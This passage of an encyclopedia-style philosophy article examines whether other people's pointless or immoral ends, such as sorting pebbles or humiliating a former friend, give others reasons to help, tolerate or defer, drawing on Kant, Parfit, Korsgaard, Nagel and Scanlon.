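# When other people's ends are immoral or seem pointless: what weight they carry

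## What does it mean for another person's end to carry weight?

An end is what a person aims at, and much of ethics concerns what one person should do about another's ends. Theories of beneficence deal with when to help, and theories of rights and toleration with when not to interfere. Utilitarianism and related theories add up the interests of many people. Few would deny that a hungry person's wish to eat matters to others in one of these ways. People agree less when an end looks pointless or vile to everyone else.

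Suppose three neighbours each ask someone for an hour's help. One wants a meal, another wants to sort pebbles by colour all day for no further purpose, and the third wants a former friend humiliated. Does the fact that they want these things give the person they ask a reason to do anything, and if so, what?

### Ends, preferences and reasons

A final end is one that a person aims at for its own sake. The same object can be a final end for one person and a means for another. If the man with the grudge wanted the humiliation only because he thought shame would get an old debt repaid, a helpful neighbour could suggest a solicitor's letter instead. But he wants it for its own sake, which makes his case harder. The pebble-sorter's end is final too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a dispute between desire-based theories, which tie reasons to whatever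 people desire, and value-based theories, which tie them to ends that are good. Here, calling something an "end" does not imply that it is good, since people can aim at worthless things.

A preference ranks one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, a definition that doesn't require action. Someone who would be pleased to hear of the friend's humiliation, but would never do anything to bring it about, has the grudge-holder's preference without his end.

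Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, which is the reason for which someone acts, from a normative reason, which is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" the act. The grudge is the man's motivating reason, but when he asks other people for help, they need to know whether there is a normative reason for what he is doing. Most normative reasons are pro tanto, which means that they count in favour of an act but can be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. There is a reason to tell it and a reason to keep quiet, and what one ought to do depends on how the two compare.

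The weight of an end is the force it has as a reason for someone other than its holder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* uses "weight" to mean how much something directly matters, so a reason that comes from something other than the end doesn't add to the end's weight. Suppose a neighbour has promised to carry a sack of pebbles up the pebble sorter's steps. The promise gives him a reason to carry it, but a promise to carry coal would also have given him a reason. Whether her end has any weight for him depends on whether it would still give him a reason to help without the promise.

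### Five ways of responding

One can respond to another person's end in at least five ways: leave its holder alone, help, count the end in a sum of interests, share it as one's own, or defer to the holder's decision. People conflate these when they speak of "respecting" what someone wants. The pebble-sorter's case helps distinguish them because it involves so few other considerations.

Leaving her alone is the least demanding response: nobody hides the pebbles or gets the council to clear her porch. "Toleration" is not quite the right word for this, because toleration requires an objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, the tolerant person thinks the practice wrong or bad but has further reasons for putting up with it, which override the objection without removing it. Someone with no objection is either indifferent, like a neighbour who shrugs at the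 pebbles, or affirms the practice. A neighbour who bristles at the pebbles merely because they are odd is in a worse position, since restraint is a virtue only when the objection is at least minimally reasonable. The entry gives the example of a racist who holds back from discriminating, who ought to give up the belief and should not be praised for his patience. The grudge-holder, unlike the sorter, does give people something to tolerate or refuse to tolerate, and which of these is right depends partly on what rights he and his former friend have.

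Helping people pursue their ends goes further than not interfering with them. Kant distinguished the two in *Groundwork* (1785) when discussing what he called meritorious duties towards others. He wrote that everyone naturally has their own happiness as an end, and that humanity could survive if people merely refrained from damaging one another's happiness. But he thought that anyone who takes seriously that other people are ends in themselves must also try, as far as possible, to further their ends. Someone can accept the duty not to interfere but reject the duty to help, or accept both but treat them differently. Many philosophers treat duties to benefit others as imperfect, which means that the agent has some discretion over when and how to assist. A neighbour with that view would always owe the sorter non-interference, but might help with the sacks only on some days or never. According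 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Scanlon denies that there is a general duty of benevolence and recognises only duties to benefit people in specific ways, such as relieving their pain. Duties of that kind would likely give the hungry neighbour a claim to some help, but the sorter would have one only if a specific duty covered sorting pebbles.

To count an end is to include it, or the good its holder gets from it, in a total. Utilitarians reason this way because they hold that morality requires only that overall well-being be as great as possible. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to turn a gravel lot, the sorter's best source of pebbles, into a playground. The councillors weigh her interest against the children's and choose the playground. They have counted her interest without helping her, and with fewer children in the town she might have kept the gravel.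 Someone can also help with an end without counting it. A friend may carry her sacks out of friendship while thinking that sorted pebbles would add nothing to an impartial total.

A council must also choose what to include in the sum. Well-being is what is good *for* someone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from moral value. Giving to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. A council that counts well-being must therefore decide whether a day of sorting is good for the sorter, whereas one that counts preferences only needs to record what she prefers.

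Sharing an end differs from helping with it, because sharing it means taking it up as one's own. If the sorter lost interest, a helper would put down the sack, since he was carrying it for her, but a neighbour who shared her end would go on sorting. Kant's wording blurs this distinction, since he held that the ends of others must as far as possible be *my* ends too. However, the helper who stops when she stops has probably done all that Kant wanted, because his task was to further her end, and she no longer has it.

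That leaves deference, which is treating another person's decision as settling what to do, whatever one thinks of its merits. Suppose the sorter goes away for a week and leaves a neighbour in charge of the trays. She has decided that the greenish-grey pebbles belong with the greens. He is sure they belong with the greys, and he may be right by her own standards of colour. If he defers, he puts them with the greens because she decided so, without weighing her decision against his reasons for disagreeing. Deference can also conflict with help. If she refuses help with the sacks because she wants to carry them herself, carrying them anyway would get more pebbles sorted, which is her end, but would override her decision.

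### Why wrong and pointless are different complaints

The grudge-holder and the pebble-sorter both have ends that others would rather not serve, but for very different reasons. An immoral end is one that it is wrong to pursue or to achieve. A pointless end is a harmless one in which an observer can see nothing worth having. Only the definition of a pointless end refers to an observer.

The man with the grudge may agree with his critics that humiliating people is cruel, and teach his children the same, yet still want his former friend humiliated. His neighbours can then argue with him from a standard he already accepts. The sorter's end breaks no standard of her own or, as far as anyone can tell, of anybody else's. Other people object to it because they have looked for a point and found none.

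People who think another person's end is pointless may not have looked at it closely. In *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings* (1899), the American philosopher William James described travelling through the mountains of North Carolina, past newly cleared valleys full of charred stumps and crooked fences. He saw squalor, and a forest destroyed for a few rows of corn. When he asked his driver what sort of people made such clearings, the man answered, "All of us," and explained that they were not happy unless they were getting one of these valleys under cultivation. James realised that the scene he found ugly was a record of struggle and success to the people who had made it. He concluded that the spectator's judgment "is sure to miss the root of the matter".

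The clearings are a fairly easy case, since they turn out to serve ends that anybody understands: food, shelter and pride in hard work. James's other main example, which he took from Robert Louis Stevenson, is closer to pebbles. Stevenson and his schoolfriends used to walk about at night with tin lanterns hidden under their buttoned coats. The lanterns stank, burned their fingers and lit nothing. The boys' whole pleasure was in knowing the lantern was there. An onlooker would have seen some cold, wet boys and could not have told from watching them what they were enjoying.

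These cases show that an observer can be wrong to call an activity pointless, typically because he doesn't know what it is like from inside, but they don't show that he is always wrong. James's "sure to miss" is too strong even for his own story, in which a driver corrected him with one remark. Asked what she gets out of sorting pebbles, the sorter may say that she likes them sorted, and there may be no further explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether an end like that gives even her a reason to pursue it, and James's examples do not settle the question.

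Moral judgments can be mistaken too, and people have condemned many ends that harmed no one. But when an end is harmful, understanding why someone wants it doesn't remove the harm. A neighbour who learned everything about the man's grudge, including the old injury and the relish with which he pictures the scene, would understand him far better and might pity him, but the friend would be no less humiliated. James seems to have seen this limit. He held that a life becomes significant wherever living it brings eagerness, which on its face would cover an eager avenger, but the people he finally asked his readers to tolerate, respect and indulge are those "harmlessly interested and happy in their own ways".

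### Reasons for everyone and reasons for someone

If the sorter's end does give somebody else a reason, it remains to say whom. Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit gave philosophers the standard vocabulary for this. In Nagel's definition of 1986, a reason is agent-neutral if its general form includes no essential reference to the person who has it, and agent-relative if it does include one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call that would make a friend happy. The caller's reason might have this general form, where *p* is any person and *A* any act:

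If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

That is agent-neutral. It is incidental that the happy person is a friend, and a call that gave a stranger as much happiness would be just as well worth making. Or the reason might have this form:

If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Here the condition mentions *p* again, so the reason is agent-relative. Ethical egoism is a theory of agent-relative reasons, since it holds that each person has reason to promote only their own welfare. Utilitarianism holds that everyone has reason to promote anyone's welfare, which makes it a theory of agent-neutral reasons.

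Principles of the same shape give four quite different accounts of the pebbles.

| If *A* will ..., then *p* has reason to promote *A* | Kind of reason | Who has reason to see the pebbles sorted |
|---|---|---|
| get pebbles sorted | agent-neutral | everyone, even if nobody wants them sorted |
| advance someone's end | agent-neutral | everyone, for as long as the sorter wants it |
| advance an end of *p*'s friend | agent-relative | the sorter's friends |
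| advance *p*'s own end | agent-relative | the sorter alone, if nobody shares her end |

Someone who believes that pebbles are simply better sorted agrees with a person whose end is to sort them, but gives no weight to her wanting them sorted. Her end carries weight for everyone if any person's end gives everyone a reason, and for only a few people if others share her reason only through friendship. So an agent-relative reason need not belong to its holder alone. Parfit called a reason agent-relative when it might not be a reason for other agents, and did not claim that it could never be one. He also set aside a trivial sort of relativity. A person on another continent has no reason to carry the sorter's sacks because he can't reach them, but the distance doesn't make the underlying reason any less neutral.

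The principle about advancing someone's end also covers the man with the grudge, so as it stands it gives everybody a reason to help him humiliate his former friend. Those who find this absurd can say that stronger reasons outweigh that reason, or that the cruelty of his end disables it, so that there was never a reason to help him at all. They could also drop the principle, but they would then need another explanation of why the hungry neighbour's wish for a meal gives anyone else a reason to help.

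The table pairs each of three ends with five responses, which makes fifteen questions that it leaves open. In the first four rows, a "yes" would mean that the end gives other people at least a pro tanto reason for the response, even if other reasons outweigh it. In the last row, a "yes" would mean that the holder's decision settles the matter.

| Response | A meal | Pebbles sorted by colour | A former friend humiliated |
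|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the holder alone | | | |
| Help | | | |
| Count the end in a sum of interests | | | |
| Share the end as one's own | | | |
| Defer to the holder's decision | | | |

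## Does a pointless end give its own holder a reason?

When asked what she gets out of sorting pebbles, the pebble-sorter may say only that she likes them sorted. If this preference gives her no reason to spend a day sorting them, it is hard to see how it could give her neighbours a reason to help her carry the sacks of pebbles, unless, as Christine Korsgaard argues, choosing an end can confer value on it.

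Philosophers have invented people much stranger than the sorter to test whether wanting something is enough to give a person a reason to act. They have made three complaints about these people that are easy to confuse: that nobody can make sense of what they want, that they are irrational to want it, and that wanting it gives them no reason to act. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin asks, "Desires can be crazy, but can they be irrational?" He limits the question to basic desires, those that don't depend on another desire. A thirsty person's desire for water is normally basic, while the desire to turn on the tap depends on it. According to Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Hubin concludes that a basic desire can't be irrational in itself, though it can be irrational because it conflicts with the person's other basic desires. The sorter's desire is basic,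 so on his view it isn't irrational, however odd it is, unless it conflicts with other things she wants.

### Mud, radios and Tuesdays

In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe imagined someone telling another person that he wants a saucer of mud. He is likely to be asked what for. Suppose he answers that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thought that a listener who took him seriously would keep trying to find out what he saw in the mud. Perhaps it was a symbol of something, or delightful in some way, or he wanted something to call his own. As Gosling explains her view in *Desirability Characterisations*, a series of questions of the form "Why do you want x?" must end in an answer that characterises x as desirable, after which asking again is pointless or impossible. "It feels lovely between the fingers" would end the series, but "it's mud" would not.

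This demand is fairly lenient. The man has to see the mud he wants "under the aspect of some good" (Anscombe, quoted in Bond 1981, *On Desiring the Desirable*), but he may be wrong that it has that good. If he thinks the mud is beautiful, he meets the demand, because beauty is a form of good even if this mud has none. Anscombe was also asking what it takes for other people to understand someone as wanting a thing. A man who answers every question with "I just want it" fails that test, but it is a further question whether the wants that pass it give anyone a reason.

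In Warren Quinn's 1993 example, usually called Radio Man, Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees to be off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else, and the state consists only of this disposition. Smithies and Weiss, who build their paper around the example, add that Radio Man is not an automaton, since he will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it and stay out if he believes they will explode. Quinn could not see how this "bizarre functional state" gave him even a prima facie reason to turn on a radio, including one he could turn on without giving anything up. That case rules out the reply that Radio Man has an ordinary reason that is outweighed by his reasons for doing something else. Quinn accepted that the state might explain the act, but he thought it would not "make the act sensible".

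The third example comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as on any other day, yet he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit argues that the day is no reason to prefer the agony, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. He compares the man to someone who draws a similarly arbitrary line by giving generously when a flood strikes people less than a mile from his home but not helping those a mile and a quarter away.

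Parfit also states the general principle that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring, and even more irrational to desire something worth avoiding. The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays breaks the second half of this principle, since agony is worth avoiding. Nobody thinks sorted pebbles are worth avoiding, so the pebble sorter breaks at most the first half.

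### From the cases to the source of reasons

Quinn's example does most of the work in an argument that reasons come from what is worth wanting:

1. Radio Man aims to turn on radios for no further purpose, and sees nothing good about their being on.
2. If aiming at something for its own sake were enough to give a person a reason to pursue it, he would have a reason to turn on a radio.
3. He has no such reason, even when it would cost him nothing.
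4. So aiming at something for its own sake is not enough to give a person a reason to pursue it.
5. If he came to enjoy the music or want the news, he would have a reason, and he would explain it by mentioning the music or the news, rather than his disposition to turn on radios.
6. The best explanation of this difference is that reasons come from whatever makes a thing worth wanting.
7. So an end with nothing in it worth wanting gives its holder no reason.

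Parfit accepts something close to step 6, since he holds that in most cases his reason for acting is what makes the thing he desires worth desiring, not the desire itself. Quinn's own conclusion was a little different, that an agent needs to think that what he is disposed to do leads to something good or away from something bad. As Smithies and Weiss point out, that thought can't be quite enough, because Radio Man might believe, completely irrationally, that radios are better on, and this belief would not give him a reason either.

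Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't apply to every end that onlookers call pointless. Step 7 covers only ends that have nothing worth having in them, and onlookers can miss something worthwhile, as William James did in North Carolina.

The move from step 4 to step 6 is also open to doubt. The first four steps show that one very bare kind of wanting isn't enough by itself to give a reason. A signature on a blank sheet of paper transfers no property, but that doesn't show that signatures do nothing in contracts. Wanting might likewise give reasons when something else accompanies it, such as liking the thing, feeling drawn to it, or having a set of values in which it has a place.

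### Reasons too small to mention

Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), rejects step 3. His theory is called Humean, after David Hume, because it explains reasons in terms of desires. In his standard example, Ronnie and Bradley are both invited to a party with dancing. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. In general, Schroeder holds that a fact is a reason for someone to do something when it helps explain why doing it would promote something that person desires.

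Almost any desire will generate reasons on this account, and Schroeder accepts that there is even a reason to eat one's car, since it contains plenty of iron. He thinks this sounds absurd because mentioning a reason suggests that it is a fairly good one. When people insist that there is "no reason" to eat a car, they may only be noticing that there is no reason worth considering. He also denies that a reason's weight must match the strength of the desire behind it, so someone obsessed with mud would not automatically have a weighty reason to get some.

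Smithies and Weiss use the same idea to defend Donald Davidson's imagined man who has a yen to drink a can of paint. Jonathan Dancy had argued that wanting to do something silly makes it no less silly. They reply that the man does have a reason to drink the paint, but the near certainty that he will get very sick far outweighs that reason. Saying he has no reason is strictly false, though it conveys the truth that he has none strong enough to act on.

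This works well for paint and cars, where there are excellent reasons on the other side, but less well for Radio Man, who may have an idle afternoon and a free radio within reach. Even a tiny reason should settle the matter when nothing opposes it, so Schroeder's account seems to imply that Radio Man would make a small mistake by walking past the radio. That implication is harder to accept than the claim that he has a reason too slight to mention.

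Schroeder could reply that Radio Man doesn't have a desire. On his account, someone who desires a thing finds facts that bear on getting it salient, and acts partly because he notices them. A bare tendency to reach for the switch might not count as a desire. Smithies and Weiss are unsatisfied with this reply. They suggest that the thought of radios upstairs could grab Radio Man's attention and lead him to go up there without his feeling at all positive about turning them on. If they are right, he lacks a feeling that noticing such facts doesn't provide.

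### Feeling like it

Ruth Chang argued in "Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?" (2004) that simply feeling like doing something can be a reason to do it. Suppose a woman can walk home by either of two equally short and pleasant streets, and takes the left-hand one because she feels like it. Someone who thinks that all reasons come from what is worth wanting will look for a benefit, such as extra enjoyment or relief from a nagging urge. Chang thought that such benefits could not account for every case, and that sometimes feeling drawn to something is itself the reason. Smithies and Weiss credit her with the related point that a thing may seem good to someone because she wants it, and then its seeming good is not her reason for wanting it.

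Their own view is close to hers. They think that feeling attracted to a prospect gives someone a reason to pursue it, because the experience presents it in a positive light. A compulsion doesn't do that. Someone with an irresistible urge to vomit feels that it is going to happen, but vomiting doesn't look at all attractive to her. They also separate attraction from enjoyment, since someone can look forward to a retirement that will bore her, or dread a party and then have a good time. So they would say that if the sorter feels drawn to the pebbles, she has a reason to sort them, even if the day turns out to be tedious.

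However, Smithies and Weiss are considering only what it makes sense for a person to do given the information she has. In a case they borrow from Bernard Williams, a man wants gin and has good grounds for thinking his glass contains it, when it actually contains petrol. He has a reason to drink in their sense, but a friend who knows about the petrol has no reason to pass him the glass. If attraction gives the sorter a reason only in this sense, her neighbours can't simply adopt it as their own.

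They also concede more than they seem to in their defence against the value-based view. They argue that someone who feels positively about doing something thereby has some reason to believe that doing it has value. But if the sorter found out for certain that sorting had no value, she would lose that reason to believe it did, and on this argument she would seem to lose her reason to sort as well. Chang makes the bolder claim that the feeling itself counts, whether or not it is evidence of anything good.

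The best example for Chang's side may be one that Parfit himself discusses. He quotes Thomas Nagel's description of a person who, for no reason at all, conceives a desire for there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. Such a person "might simply like the idea". Parfit calls this an excellent whim, and not irrational, though he thinks parsley in the sea would be a poor one. He explains that the object of an apparently crazy desire may be aesthetically appealing. Perhaps parsley on the moon is, but that sounds like an explanation of why people like the idea. If liking the idea is enough, defenders of the value-based view have conceded most of what Chang wanted. If it isn't enough, a person who was charmed by the idea of parsley in the sea would have no reason to put any there, which seems harsh when the whim is harmless.

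Parfit makes a larger exception for physical likes and dislikes. He loves cold showers and others hate them, and many people can't bear the squeak of chalk although they don't mind very similar noises. He says none of these desires can be irrational. If the sorter likes handling pebbles the way he likes cold showers, he would not call her desire irrational.

### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

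Sharon Street gives a more radical defence of desire-based reasons in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), arguing that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values and the facts. A perfectly consistent eccentric therefore has whatever reasons his eccentric values imply. She accepts this even for an imaginary Caligula whose values consistently favour torturing people, though other people might have every reason to stop him.

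Street thinks readers find the man with the Tuesdays irrational partly because they haven't imagined him in enough detail. Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two ways she fills in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he wakes up on Tuesday horrified at what he has arranged and tries to undo it, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. In the other, the man, whom Street calls Indy, stays indifferent to Tuesday's pain when Tuesday comes. He lies calmly through the operation, rather as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. It isn't clear that he suffers in the ordinary way, so choosing the Tuesday operation looks fairly sensible.

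But Indy differs from the man in the original example, who minds his pain on Tuesdays as much as anyone would. Chappell objects that Indy's choice has an ordinary point. In a dungeon with no other clue to the date, Indy could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. His detachment doesn't depend on any belief about the date, so he really prefers to have his pain when it won't make him suffer, and most people would prefer that too.

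Chappell then offers Indy a choice meant to separate the two preferences. A machine will make him suffer either intensely on Tuesday, while he believes it is Wednesday and so can't detach himself from the suffering, or moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as ever. Street could consistently accept this second result and insist that Indy still has a reason, given his values, but the extra detail would then no longer make her view easier to believe.

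Future-Tuesday indifference is therefore a serious problem for Street, but it shows less about the pebble sorter. It is hard to deny that agony gives the man a reason to avoid it whatever he prefers, so at least some reasons don't depend on what a person already values. But wanting something harmless can still sometimes give a reason, for all this shows. Someone can think both that the man has a strong reason to move the operation to Wednesday and that the sorter has some reason to sort.

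### Counting grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described an intelligent man who makes a living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls expected readers to look for a hidden explanation, and suggested that the man might have learned early in life to dislike company and counts grass to avoid it. But Rawls allowed that if the man really enjoys nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then counting grass is his good, or at least is central to it.

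Rawls defined a person's good by the plan of life that would be most rational for that person. The plan has to satisfy principles of rational choice, such as taking effective means to one's ends, and it has to be the one the person would choose after careful thought with full knowledge of the relevant facts. These conditions don't limit what the plan can aim at, so Rawls had to accept that counting blades of grass could be someone's good. He did believe that people tend to enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities become more developed and complex. He called this the Aristotelian Principle, and it would explain why few people devote their lives to counting grass. But he treated it as a generalisation about human psychology, and he introduced the grass-counter to show that his definition would hold even if the generalisation were false.

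On Rawls's definition, then, the waste of a mathematical gift counts against the man's plan only if it would matter to him after full reflection. He surely has reason to follow a plan that is rational for him, though whether getting what he wants makes him better off is a separate dispute. But his present enthusiasm doesn't by itself make a plan rational. If he counted grass only because he was afraid of people, and could get over the fear, a different plan might well be the rational one.

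Still, the grass-counter enjoys counting, so he is a poor example of someone who merely wants something. Quinn or Parfit could agree that his pleasure gives him a reason to count. Radio Man gets no pleasure from turning on radios. Michael Smith, whom Smithies and Weiss quote, suggested that Radio Man turns them on without liking the result. He would be less baffling if he liked having them on.

Something similar may be true of the sorter. Sorting may calm her. That would explain her day on the porch, but then a long bath might do as well, and if she turned down the bath, she would presumably want more than calm. Or she may be proud that she can tell apart forty shades of grey that nobody else can, in which case a machine that sorted every pebble in a minute would not help her. Pleasure is harder to separate from the pebbles. She may enjoy seeing them sorted because she wanted them sorted,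 and then nobody could give her the same pleasure while ignoring what she wants.

Suppose, finally, that she takes no pleasure in the sorting or its result, isn't calmer for it, has no skill she cares about and doesn't feel drawn to the pebbles, but finds herself sorting them anyway. She is now like Radio Man, and it is hard to see what reason she has to go on. But she could no longer say, as she did at the start, that she likes them sorted.

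## Do other people's pointless ends give us reasons to help?

If the pebble-sorter likes handling pebbles, she has some reason to spend a day sorting them. Her neighbours could accept this and still see no reason to carry her sacks. Kant would have disagreed with them. He held that because other people are ends in themselves, we must make their ends our own as far as possible, and he didn't require us to see the point of those ends first.

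Kant's phrase "end in itself" is an odd description of a person, because an end is normally something to bring about, and a person already exists. Theunissen, in *The Value of Humanity*, takes Kant to mean that a person is someone for whose sake others act and who limits what those others may do.

Kant let the helper refuse some requests, however. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he wrote that other people decide what belongs to their own happiness, but that a helper may refuse them many things they think will make them happy if the helper disagrees and they have no right to those things. He also limited the duty to permissible ends, so it never covered the man with the grudge. A neighbour who believes that another day of sorting will leave the sorter lonely and miserable may decline to carry her sacks. But if he has been storing her sacks in his shed, he must return them when she asks,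 whatever he thinks of the sorting, because she has a right to them.

He also may not replace her idea of her happiness with his own. Kant says later in the book that nobody benefits a person by forcing a gift on him, except in the case of young children and the insane. A neighbour who leaves a box of novels on the porch instead of the pebbles hasn't helped her in Kant's sense. The permission to refuse depends on whether the end would make her happy, not on whether it has a point. A neighbour who can see that sorting makes her happy, but sees no other point in it, can't refuse on this ground. He has only the discretion that Kant allows everyone over when and how much to help.

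### Can choosing an end make it valuable?

Christine Korsgaard offered an influential reconstruction of Kant's reasoning in *Kant's Formula of Humanity* (1986). Applied to the sorter, it runs roughly like this:

1. When the sorter rationally chooses to sort pebbles, she takes sorting them to be good.
2. Sorted pebbles are not good in themselves. On a planet where nobody cared about pebbles, it wouldn't matter whether they were sorted.
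3. So what makes sorting them good must be that she, a rational being with interests, has chosen it.
4. She must therefore regard her capacity for rational choice as able to confer value on what she chooses.
5. Other people have the same capacity, so she must regard their choices as conferring value too.
6. Her neighbours are in the same position. They must regard her sorting as good because she has chosen it, and so as something they have reason to help with.

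Korsgaard's chocolate example, from *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993), illustrates the idea behind steps 2 and 3. It is much more sensible to think that chocolate is valuable because people like it than to think that it has a value of its own, which taste buds detect. On the second view, a person who dislikes chocolate is missing something.

The argument is about rational choice, so it gives no value to things people merely find themselves doing. Radio Man is disposed to turn on radios, but he could offer no reason for choosing to. But many harmless, eccentric ends would qualify, so the argument would give other people a reason to help with them.

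Critics have attacked most of the steps. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* lists Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton among those who see problems in basing value on what a chooser is committed to. An obvious worry is that steps 4 to 6 are about what people must believe when they choose, and such beliefs can be false. Someone who sets out to trisect every angle with ruler and compass has to suppose that it is possible, and it isn't. Step 1 is doubtful too, since a woman who takes the left-hand street because she feels like it may not think her route is good in any sense that other people ought to recognise.

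Step 5 has caused the most trouble. Korsgaard's best-known defence of it relies on the claim that reasons are public by nature. In *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, de Maagt (2018) thinks critics were right to reject that defence. In the 1986 paper he finds a different one, which he calls the argument from the sufficiency of agency. The idea seems to be that if being an agent is enough to give the sorter's choices their standing, it must be enough for anyone else's.

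That rules out a sorter who thinks that only her own choices matter. But she could treat everyone's agency alike and still believe that her choice makes sorting good for her, that her neighbour's choice makes his fishing good for him, and that neither has any reason to help the other. To establish a reason to carry sacks, Korsgaard needs to show that the value one person's choice confers gives other people reasons too.

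Theunissen tries to reach a similar conclusion without Kant's framework. She argues that people have value because they can have final ends and so can live lives that are good for them, and that this gives everyone reason to help others realise their ends. Her account avoids the claim that choice creates value. How strongly it supports helping the sorter depends on whether sorting contributes to a life that is good for her, a question for theories of welfare.

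### Kilimanjaro and the headache

Thomas Nagel once thought that every reason a person has is matched by a reason for everyone else. His argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), as Korsgaard summarises it, starts with a stranger tormenting someone. The victim resents this as well as disliking it, which shows that he thinks his tormentor has a reason to stop, namely that the victim doesn't like it. But to a stranger, the victim is merely some person or other, so he is committed to thinking that any person's reasons make a claim on everyone, including himself.

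By the time Nagel wrote *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he had changed his mind about some ends. He thought that if he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. But if he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he has a reason to climb it, while other people have little or no reason to care whether he gets to the top. This is so even if he would put up with a headache to get there, so the strength of his reason doesn't determine the strength of theirs.

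Nagel thought that pleasure, freedom from pain, basic needs, self-respect and access to opportunities give other people reasons to help, as a headache does, but that personal projects such as climbing Kilimanjaro or learning the piano do not. He explained the difference by asking how far one person's authority to create value for everybody should extend. Suppose a professor wants a statue of herself on campus. It would be strange if her desire gave everyone else a reason to put it up, since she has no special standing to decide what the campus should look like. But she seems the right person to decide whether her own inner states are good or bad.

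Getting the statue might also please the professor, and Nagel agreed that her pleasure gives others a reason to help. To set pleasure aside, he imagined that she wants the statue to stand after her death. If her desire still gave everyone a reason to help, she would control how the campus looks even after she died. Korsgaard notes in passing that the example assumes nobody else has wishes about the campus, and that some people, once they notice this, are tempted to let her have the statue.

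On Nagel's view, the sorter's neighbours have reasons to relieve her backache and to oppose a council that locks her indoors. If sorting gives her pleasure, they also have some reason to help her enjoy it. But only she has a reason to care whether the greys end up in the right tray.

Korsgaard objects that Nagel never mentions why anybody would want to climb Kilimanjaro. A climber can usually explain why. She may talk about the views, the struggle with the weather, or getting over her fears, and she doesn't think the climb is worth making merely because she wants to make it. Korsgaard's own ambition is to write a book on Kant's ethics that every ethics class will require. She thinks someone should write a book that good, and she wants to be the one who does. Her ambition would be strange if she simply wanted her book on the reading lists and saw writing a good one as the way to get it there.

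The first half of her ambition gives other people a reason to want such a book, but only she and perhaps her friends care about the second half. She doesn't think even she should treat her wish to be the author as a reason. If it were one, she would have a reason to stop a rival scholar from finishing first.

Hobbies don't usually have this structure, as Korsgaard acknowledges. A man who collects barbed wire need not believe that someone ought to be collecting it. She argues that other people should see in his hobby the human capacity to find something interesting in whatever happens to be around. They should help him because they respect him, without first deciding whether barbed wire is worth collecting. She even thinks that people wrong him if they make their help conditional on approving of his end.

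She doesn't conclude that everyone must promote everyone's ambitions, which would be impossible, and she denies that different people's reasons can add up to a larger one. But someone nearby who needs immediate help to carry out an ambition does give others a reason to act. If the sorter is stuck halfway up her own steps with a sack, the man walking past has a reason to help her, though perhaps a man on the other side of town does not.

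This seems right about small favours. A stranger with a spare tent peg would be mistaken to think that a climber's need for one gave him no reason to hand it over. Nagel could reply that the reason comes from the disappointment the climber would feel if he had to turn back. But the stranger would probably hand over the peg without wondering how disappointed the climber would be.

Korsgaard's reply is less helpful when an end really is pointless. If respect for a person were enough, the professor's wish for a statue would give passers-by a reason too. Yet Korsgaard calls that wish a stupid piece of vanity, and suggests that it may not give even the professor a reason. She also says that someone who answers "I just want to" is protecting himself from people who won't understand his reason, rather than stating it. So she seems to expect that he has a reason patient listeners could come to understand.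 That is a good assumption about a neighbour who sorts pebbles. If it turned out to be false, Korsgaard's view would offer the sorter no more than Nagel's does.

### A monument instead of dinner

The sorter might care about her pebbles more than most people care about anything, but T. M. Scanlon's best-known example suggests that this wouldn't give her a correspondingly strong claim to help. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) describes a man who would rather eat badly than give up building a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this preference makes the man's claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat, even if both kinds of help would burden other people equally. He allows that the man may have some claim, given how much the monument means to him. But the strength of a stranger's claim depends on what kind of interest is at stake.

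The essay, which Scanlon (2003) later included in *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, starts from a problem that nearly all moral theories face, which is how to compare what one person gains with what another gives up. Utilitarians need such comparisons to add up benefits, and people who want equal shares need them to tell when shares are equal. Scanlon calls a standard for these comparisons subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective if it doesn't. On a subjective standard, the monument would have to rank above dinner, because the man prefers it. Most people seem to use an objective standard, on which food is more urgent.

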